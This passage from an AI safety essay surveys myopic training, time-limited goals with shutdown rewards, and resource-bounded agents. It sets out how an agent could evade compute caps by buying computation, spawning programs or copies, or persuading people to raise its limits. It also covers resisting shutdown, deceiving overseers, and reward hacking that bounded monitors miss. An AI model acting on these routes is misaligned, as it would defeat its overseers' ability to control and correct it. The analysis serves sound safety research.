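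A designer might hope to use the horizon as a dial, with each extra step making the agent more capable and less safe. This is often roughly true, but Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample with three steps and two paths. An agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The following rewards would produce this result:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
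|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

The one-step agent prefers 1 to −1 and takes the upper path. The two-step agent prefers 9 to −9 and takes the lower path. An agent that considered all three steps would take the upper path.

A myopic agent can also carry out a multi-step hack by accident. If disabling a sensor earns an immediate reward, the agent will do it for that reward, and can then exploit the disabled sensor in later steps without having planned to. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon rules out any class of hacks. They expect such accidents to be rare and argue that they are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

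### Myopic agents that act on long plans

MONA makes training myopic, but this does not ensure that the trained agent reasons myopically. For example, training rewards language models for predicting one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

A myopic agent can carry out a long plan through imitation. An agent whose only objective is to predict a chess grandmaster's next move will, if it predicts well, play out the grandmaster's forty-move strategy. If the person or system it imitates is pursuing a harmful long-term plan, the agent will carry out that plan too.

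*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, another forum essay, replies that myopia still helps in this case because the agent has no reason to manipulate people into being easier to predict later. The agent may also have to build an explicit model of whatever it imitates, which people could then inspect. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that such an agent would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. These replies concern the agent's own motives and do not make it safe to imitate something dangerous, so someone still has to choose a trustworthy target, as with a quantilizer's base distribution.

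An agent that cares only about its immediate reward may still have reasons to act for the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives the agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. Declining to press it resembles deception during training, since in both cases the agent gives up reward now for more later.

The agent might decline because it expects its earlier and later selves to reason exactly as it does. If they all press, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9, whereas each gets 0 if none press. So an agent that treats its choice as evidence about its earlier selves' choices will not press, even though it cares only about the current episode.

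Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. Suppose instead that pressing the button costs 10 points at every time step after the 1,000th. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is already past step 1,000 expects to lose more than the 1 point it would gain. Similarly, an agent unsure whether it is in training or in use might behave deceptively in case the benefit is immediate.

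LCDT, short for "lonely causal decision theory", is an attempt to rule out such reasoning. The agent predicts the effects of its actions but assumes they will not change other agents' decisions or its own future ones. It therefore sees no benefit in misleading an overseer to influence what the overseer does next, but it also sees no benefit in asking someone to open a door. The method requires the agent to recognize which things in its model of the world are agents. If it modeled a person as a collection of mechanical parts, it could plan to deceive that person.

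An agent that reasons myopically could still have different goals, such as not pressing the button or doing well in training. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. The essay argues that a goal such as doing well in training is unlikely to arise in practice, because it is more complicated than most things developers train for.

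### When training rewards influence over later episodes

A discount factor of 0 stops training from crediting an action with later rewards, but other parts of the training process may still favor agents that influence those rewards. According to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that a discount of 0 does not fully remove the incentive for non-myopic behavior. One of their tests used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's choice in one episode affected its reward in the next. Developers usually assume episodes are independent, and the test breaks that assumption to reveal non-myopic behavior that would otherwise stay hidden.

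The button example shows how this can happen. With a discount of 0, updating the agent after each action rewards pressing, because pressing earns 1 point in that episode. But if the developers train 20 agents side by side and periodically replace the lowest-scoring ones with copies of the highest-scoring, selection favors agents that never press. Those agents average 0 points per episode, while agents that always press average about −9. Selection favors not pressing even though no individual update rewarded it.

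The same pressure could affect a news recommendation system. If its developers keep whichever version gets the most clicks over several months, they may select one that gradually makes readers' tastes narrower and easier to satisfy, even if they trained each version only to get the next click.

A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects this behavior mainly when developers select among whole agents. The commenter expects standard training, which updates individual actions, to push agents toward pressing. Designers could therefore avoid selecting agents by their long-run scores, or keep one episode from affecting the next. Both are difficult for a system in public use, because its outputs today change what users do tomorrow and developers naturally keep the version that performs best.

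### Choosing a time limit

Nobody knows how to choose the right horizon for a capable general-purpose agent. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* notes that a horizon that is too short makes the agent uncompetitive, and one that is too long leaves room for deception. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could try every horizon and see where hacking began because they already knew what the hack was. Farquhar and colleagues say designers usually won't know how complex the hack is and will have to estimate conservatively.

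A faster or more capable agent may also need a shorter limit. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. That might allow long steps for a weak agent, but the longest safe step for a strongly superhuman one might be very short, and they do not know how short.

### Goals with an end date

A designer can give an agent a goal that ends at a fixed time, instead of making it ignore the future after each action. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in a post titled "You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow". The title is a reply to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, and so has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its task.

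Dalrymple's agent works on its task for a set period, such as a day, and then receives a large reward for shutting down. Let G be the most that its work during the day could add to its score, and let the shutdown reward be C × G. Suppose the agent has some plan that is certain to end in shutdown. Any plan with a probability p of failing to shut down loses p × C × G compared with that one, and can gain at most G from doing the task better. The agent will therefore accept p only if

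p ≤ 1/C

With C = 1,000, the agent shuts down at least 99.9% of the time. It can still plan across the whole day, unlike an agent with γ = 0.

The agent would not necessarily accept correction, since it might resist anyone who tried to switch it off before the day ended. Dalrymple revised the post's conclusion after a commenter pointed this out.

The commenter also objected that the agent could never be certain it would shut down, so it might take drastic precautions, like the car painter guarding its garage. For example, it might build another machine to switch it off if the first attempt failed. Dalrymple replied that a moderate shutdown reward would make such precautions hardly worthwhile. If C is 1,000 and the chance of a failed shutdown is 1 in 10,000, eliminating that chance is worth only a tenth of G.

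The commenter answered that even a small gain is worth pursuing if the agent gives up nothing to get it. An agent that finishes its task at noon has half a day left and no better use for it. Dalrymple agreed that the time limit would probably work well with satisficing, and suggested having the agent use as little energy as possible once it had reached its best expected score. The end date limits how long the agent has a reason to act, but a further rule like this one is needed to stop the agent from using all of that time.

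## Bounded agents and work done outside the limit

A bounded agent is designed to work within fixed limits on time, computation or other resources. Researchers in bounded rationality study how such an agent can do as well as possible, while some safety proposals impose limits so that the agent does less well and people can keep control of it. These proposals work only if the agent does all its searching inside the limit, and a capable agent has several ways to search outside it.

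### Making the best use of limited resources

Herbert Simon developed the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s as an alternative to the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory. Real people cannot compare every option, so they use rules of thumb that save effort and usually give a good enough answer. Stuart Russell later defined a stricter standard for AI, called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would earn a higher expected score:

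best program = the program p, among all those machine M can run, with the highest V(p, M)

V is the expected score from running p on M, after accounting for whatever the agent loses by taking time to think. The machine's limits reduce the number of programs to choose from, but the agent still maximizes within those limits.

Suppose the car-painting machine can find a plan worth 0.90 in 10 seconds or one worth 0.95 in a minute. If there is no penalty for thinking time, the bounded-optimal program uses the whole minute. If each second subtracts 0.002 from the score, the program stops early, because the early plan scores 0.88 and the later one 0.83. This apparent mildness depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty falls to 0.0002 per second, the early plan scores 0.898 and the later one 0.938, so the program uses the whole minute again. Similarly, someone who rents the first decent apartment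 because viewings are tiring would keep looking if viewings took no effort.

Bounded optimality also doesn't favor ordinary plans. A bounded-optimal program chooses a drastic plan if that is the highest-scoring one the machine can find in a minute, and it rents a second computer if doing so would raise the expected score.

### Limits that keep a system weak

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses "stunting", or limiting an AI's abilities or the information it receives. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, gives two of his reservations. It may be hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe while keeping it useful, and a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information.

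A commenter in the reading group proposed stunting an AI by hiding all program code from it and deleting anything resembling code from its memory, so that it could not learn to improve itself. Another replied that analyzing structure is probably an essential part of general intelligence. An AI that could not change its own program might also build a stronger intelligence in its data.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, suggest specific limits. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task if its designers have deliberately held it to human ability, much as game developers give computer-controlled enemies poor aim. For a general AI, they recommend:

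- less than 10 gigabytes of storage, since the compressed text of English Wikipedia takes up about 12 and permanent access to it could make the system superhuman
- a working memory that can refer to only two or three stored items at a time
- artificial delays, which grow longer as decisions become more complicated
- fewer operations per second than a human brain performs, which they put at no more than 10^17
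- human biases, such as the tendency to plan badly, which they think would stop the system from planning a successful takeover

The storage limit now looks far too high. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered competition mathematics problems in one of the best-of-N experiments, has fewer than 8 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fit within 10 gigabytes.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that capping an AI's operations is not enough to hold it to human ability, because evolution did not necessarily give the brain efficient algorithms and an AI might do much more with each operation. They also argue that fully specifying the limits of human thought is at least as hard as passing the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. They add that preventing self-improvement might be very difficult, that a system so heavily constrained might not be generally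 intelligent, and that their approach cannot produce a safe superintelligence.

Eric Drexler proposed bounding tasks as well as resources. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, he described AI systems as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources". On the forum LessWrong, such services are contrasted with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. A translation service, for example, takes a text, returns a translation and stops.

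Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that many services together could perform a wide range of tasks at a superhuman level, including developing new services, without any single agent in charge. Unlike stunting, this approach does not require weak components. Drexler also argues that strongly optimizing a system for one bounded task can constrain what else it does, and that a service can safely have broad knowledge of the world. Resource limits apply at the boundaries between services.

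Drexler says this approach would reduce the problem of controlling AGI agents but not solve it. Services could make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent, and researchers would need to study how to keep a collection of services from behaving like such an agent. He later wrote that his model anticipates a world where dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, perhaps unavoidably.

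### Search that the limit does not count

The argument for resource limits depends on the limit counting all search. Amortized search goes uncounted because it happens before the agent starts running, and the agent can cause more uncounted search while it runs.

The most direct way for an agent to get around a compute limit is to acquire more computation. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that limited hardware is no real restriction if an AI can buy computing power online. Taylor and colleagues cite Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that most goals give a highly capable system reason to acquire resources, including computers and energy. A cap can strengthen this incentive, because extra computation often helps most when an agent has little. Omohundro's argument is about incentives and does not establish how often real agents act on them.

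Using outside computation can be harmless. Taylor and colleagues imagine a team that asks an AI for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The team might welcome a plan to rent computers and search widely for remedies, but reject one that built huge numbers of robotic laboratories and damaged the biosphere. A ban on outside computation would rule out both plans.

An agent can also hand work to another program. Suppose it is allowed to compare only 100 options, but it can write and run code. It could write a 20-line program that compares a billion options and returns the best. The agent itself would have considered only one option, well within its limit.

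People can do the extra work too. An agent with a bank account could hire them, and one without could ask its users for help or try to persuade them to raise its limit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider an AI that manipulates people into changing its code, and argue that a system limited to human intelligence would lack the superhuman social skills to do this. Their argument assumes that the other limits have already worked. The AI also might not need superhuman skills, since ordinary people regularly persuade their colleagues to change software.

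It is hard to say when an agent has delegated optimization. Arbital gives the example of a thermostat, which forces part of the world toward a particular temperature. An agent that installs one has added a small optimizer to its surroundings. A rule against delegation that allows thermostats but not a second AI needs a cutoff somewhere among the many devices between the two.

A limit on effort can make building a stronger optimizer more attractive. Arbital observes that a sufficiently intelligent person who felt lazy might build an AGI to do a job because that was easier than doing it themselves. Suppose a task takes 500 units of work, building and starting an unrestricted optimizer takes 50, and the agent's budget is 100. The agent can finish only by building the optimizer. Language-model agents face the same situation when a shortcut fits within their budget and honest work does not.

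### Many limited copies

Developers can defeat a limit on each agent by running many copies. If 1,000 agents each examine 100 candidates, together they examine 100,000. Suppose a disastrous output turns up once in a million draws, and the proxy ranks it above everything else. One agent has about a 0.01% chance of drawing that output, while the 1,000 agents together have about a 10% chance.

| Arrangement | Chance that the disastrous output is chosen |
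|---|---|
| One agent examines 100 candidates | 0.01% |
| 1,000 agents work on separate tasks and each acts on its own best candidate | 0.01% for each agent, 9.5% for at least one |
| 1,000 agents work on one task and a program picks the best of their choices | 9.5% for that task |

When a program picks the best of the agents' choices, the result is the same as best-of-N with N equal to 100,000. Any output can then become up to 100,000 times as likely, rather than 100 times, even though every agent stays within its limit. When the agents work separately, each decision is as safe as before, but the total risk grows with the number of decisions.

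Agents that share what they learn can search more efficiently than this. In the earlier example, 20 questions that each halved the possibilities were enough to find a target hidden among 2^20 outcomes. Twenty agents that were each allowed one question could also find it if every agent passed its answer to the next. The one-question limit would then hardly constrain the group, even though it would severely constrain each agent.

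Bostrom calls a sufficiently capable group of this kind a collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, another summary from the reading group, explains that such a system does especially well at tasks its members can divide up and work on in parallel. Its operators can improve it by adding members or organizing them better. Reorganizing can strengthen the group without changing any member's memory, speed or search budget.

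### Mildness that survives delegation

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed on Arbital that a mild optimizer should be reflectively stable. A design is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it is content to keep using it, and reflectively stable if the agent also prefers keeping it to switching to a different design. A satisficer is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it will accept another satisficer as its successor but may also accept a maximizer.

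Yudkowsky argues that building a second AI that optimizes hard should not count as mild, however little effort it takes the first AI, though building one that is equally mild could be acceptable. He applies the same standard to optimizers that an agent creates as a side effect, inside itself or in its surroundings. Their optimizing power should count toward the agent's total, and the agent should reject a plan if the total is too high.

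A resource limit alone does not have this property. An agent that maximizes a proxy with a budget of 100 candidates has no preference for small budgets. A copy with a budget of a million would probably score higher, so the agent would have reason to replace itself with that copy if it could.

A quantilizer comes closer. If one in a million actions drawn from its base distribution builds a powerful optimizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will take such an action at most once in 10,000. This bound depends on how rare such actions are in the base distribution, not on how much work they take. Yudkowsky considers this progress toward reflective stability but doesn't think quantilizing is exactly what designers want. For example, if good long-run outcomes are very unlikely by default, a quantilizer may deliberately fall short of them.

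Yudkowsky expected progress to come mainly from theory, because the machine-learning systems of the time rarely built other optimizers and toy problems could not represent the issue well. Researchers can now observe some kinds of delegation in coding agents that write and run their own programs. But it is easier to see that an agent has started another program than to measure how hard that program optimizes.

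Taylor and colleagues proposed tuning an AI's abilities to produce good-enough results, which required that the AI have no incentive to modify itself or outsource its computation. A resource limit would be much more useful under that condition, but designers would still need to find a setting that allowed the AI to do the task and ruled out extreme solutions.

The condition is difficult to meet. Taylor and colleagues note that simply rewarding an AI for shutting down when people want it to gives it a reason to make people want that. Another approach is to keep the AI uncertain about its goal, so that it defers to the people who know what they intended. But if it becomes confident in a wrong answer, the old incentives return. An AI that wrongly concluded that people value only the sensation of pleasure might gather resources to put as many people as possible on opiates.

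Researchers have also tried to design agents that are indifferent to whether people change the agents' goals. Taylor and colleagues wanted such an agent to have no incentive to cause or prevent the change, to preserve people's ability to make it, and to hold reasonable beliefs about how it happens. In 2016 they knew of no design that met all these requirements. They hoped a solution might also produce an AI with no incentive to change how much computation it could use. Such a solution would work by shaping the AI's goals, so the resource limit would depend on the kind of work on goals that it had seemed to make unnecessary.

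### Counting the whole system

A designer might reply that the agent's preferences don't matter if something outside it enforces the limit. The limit could cover the whole system, including every copy of the agent and every program it starts. If 1,000 copies had to share a budget of 100 candidates, at most 100 of them could examine one. Operating systems can already enforce such a rule on a single machine by placing a program and everything it starts under one cap.

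This reply answers much of the objection, because an agent gains no extra compute by copying itself or starting a second program if they all share one limit. But the reply works only if someone controls every route out of the system. *Superintelligence 13* points out that an AI must interact with the world to be useful, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. An agent that can send email can ask someone else to run a computation, and the meter on the agent's own machine won't count it.

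Enforcing a limit across many computers would need their owners' cooperation. Keep the Future Human, a policy proposal, would have hardware report its computation use to its custodian and to an international agency. The agency would agree on limits with the participating governments, the governments would make those limits legally binding, and the plan accounts for improvements in algorithms. This could make it harder to obtain large amounts of computation secretly. A designer who wanted to keep one agent mild would also need to know which computations that agent had requested, since total use does not distinguish its work from anyone else's.

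Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest recording which processes an AI runs, when it runs them and how much computing power each uses, and preventing the AI from deleting the records. This would make delegated work easier to trace as long as it stayed on monitored machines. Work done by people would be much harder to count. By Trazzi and Yampolskiy's upper estimate of the brain's computing power, an hour of a person's help would amount to 3.6 × 10^20 operations, but the true figure could be far lower.

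Even perfect metering doesn't count computation done before the metering began. For example, the agent could download a trained model and use the results of a search that would have exceeded its budget many times over. To prevent this, designers would have to decide which tools and information the agent may use, and that restricts its abilities more directly than a cap on computation does.

A limit on one system also does not constrain its competitors. *Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing AI research, because a controlled AI may be overtaken by one whose developers were less careful. The summary adds that this comparison may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might still be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one or help create a more stable situation.

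### Short-sighted parts and far-sighted wholes

A system may still make long plans even if its designers limit how far ahead each part looks. Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, disagreed about whether those plans would bring the dangers of far-sighted reasoning.

Participants in one discussion read Yudkowsky as positing something like a conservation law: if a system's plans reliably bring about specific, far-reaching results, some part of the process must have reasoned about those results. If a group of short-sighted reasoners produces such plans, either some of them are not really short-sighted or together they form a far-sighted reasoner. On this view, dividing the reasoning among many parts changes where it happens but does not make it safer.

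Hubinger answered that he was proposing a single myopic model, not a collection of reasoners. The model would imitate a process that can solve long-term problems. One candidate is HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The model would reason about distant consequences when it needed to predict the process's answer, but it would have no long-term aim of its own and therefore no reason to deceive anyone.

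One participant, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, objected that an accurate imitation of a deceptive process would also be deceptive. An imitation too poor to reproduce the deception would probably also fail to reproduce the useful planning. No simple filter could remove the deception and keep the planning, because the difference between wanted and unwanted strategies depends on human values. Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceptive process would produce deception, and said the solution was to imitate one that was not deceptive. Designers would have to imitate HCH because HCH itself would be far too inefficient to run.

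Yudkowsky objected that imitations faithful enough for this purpose would arrive many years too late, and that imperfect ones would kill people if scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger considered this a fair objection to training a model to behave like a person and then amplifying it. He instead wanted a model whose actual objective was imitation, and thought such models might be simple enough for training to find.

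They also discussed whether the imitator would seek more computation in order to imitate better. Hubinger argued that it would not if its objective concerned only which actions it outputs, not the state of the world. He cited a proof by Alex Turner that the usual incentives to gather resources disappear for objectives defined over an agent's actions and observations. Hubinger acknowledged that designers would still have to make training produce an agent with such an objective, and the proof does not show how to do that.

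Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe but not capable enough, so designers would need a more powerful myopic objective. One option he mentioned, rewarding a model for predicting how people's opinions will change, might lead it to exploit their approval. Drexler's services also combine parts into a larger system, but they do not require imitation. *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that a system made of rational agents need not itself maximize anything, but it adds that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior need more study. A system of short-sighted parts may therefore be safe, but the short-sightedness of its parts does not guarantee this.

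### Rare cases that bounded overseers miss

Limits on the people and programs that supervise an AI can also cause problems. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. A group of N agents, including people, has M objectives, each of which assigns a score to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores are close enough.

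In the worst case, even agents with unlimited computing power have to exchange a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Here ε is the largest difference in expected scores that they will tolerate. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

Nayebi then considers agents with limited computation. They can evaluate an objective in a given state and draw samples from one another's beliefs, but they have no explicit description of either. In the hardest case, something rare makes two agents' beliefs differ by a small amount ν. The agents then need a number of samples at least proportional to 1/ν before sending their first message. If ν is one in a million, that is on the order of a million samples.

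If a rare event's probability shrinks exponentially with the number of possible states, D, the number of samples needed to observe it grows in proportion to e^D, which is about 485 million for 20 states and 5 × 10^21 for 50. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" for bounded agents in large state spaces, because their finite samples will miss some rare states where the objective goes badly wrong.

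The exponential result covers only sampling-tree protocols, in which agents learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. It also uses a worst-case set of beliefs, chosen to make the important state extremely rare. With 20 states, someone who could list and inspect them all would not have to wait for the rare one to appear. The theorem therefore proves that some cases are intractable for these methods, but not that every large environment contains such a case.

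An AI won't necessarily exploit a bad state that its overseers miss. If they all search by drawing random samples, a state rare enough for the overseers to miss is also hard for the AI to find. The danger is greater when the AI can search more efficiently than its overseers, for instance by using the environment's structure to go straight to the bad state. In that case, capping the AI's computation might help, but capping the overseers' computation would make the problem worse.

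More computation would not completely remove the problem. Nayebi proves that for one class of methods, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the communication needed grows at least in proportion to D even if the agents have unlimited computing power. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a small number of objectives and concentrating tests on the states where a failure would do the most harm. If overseers know which states those are, they can test them thoroughly without covering the rest.
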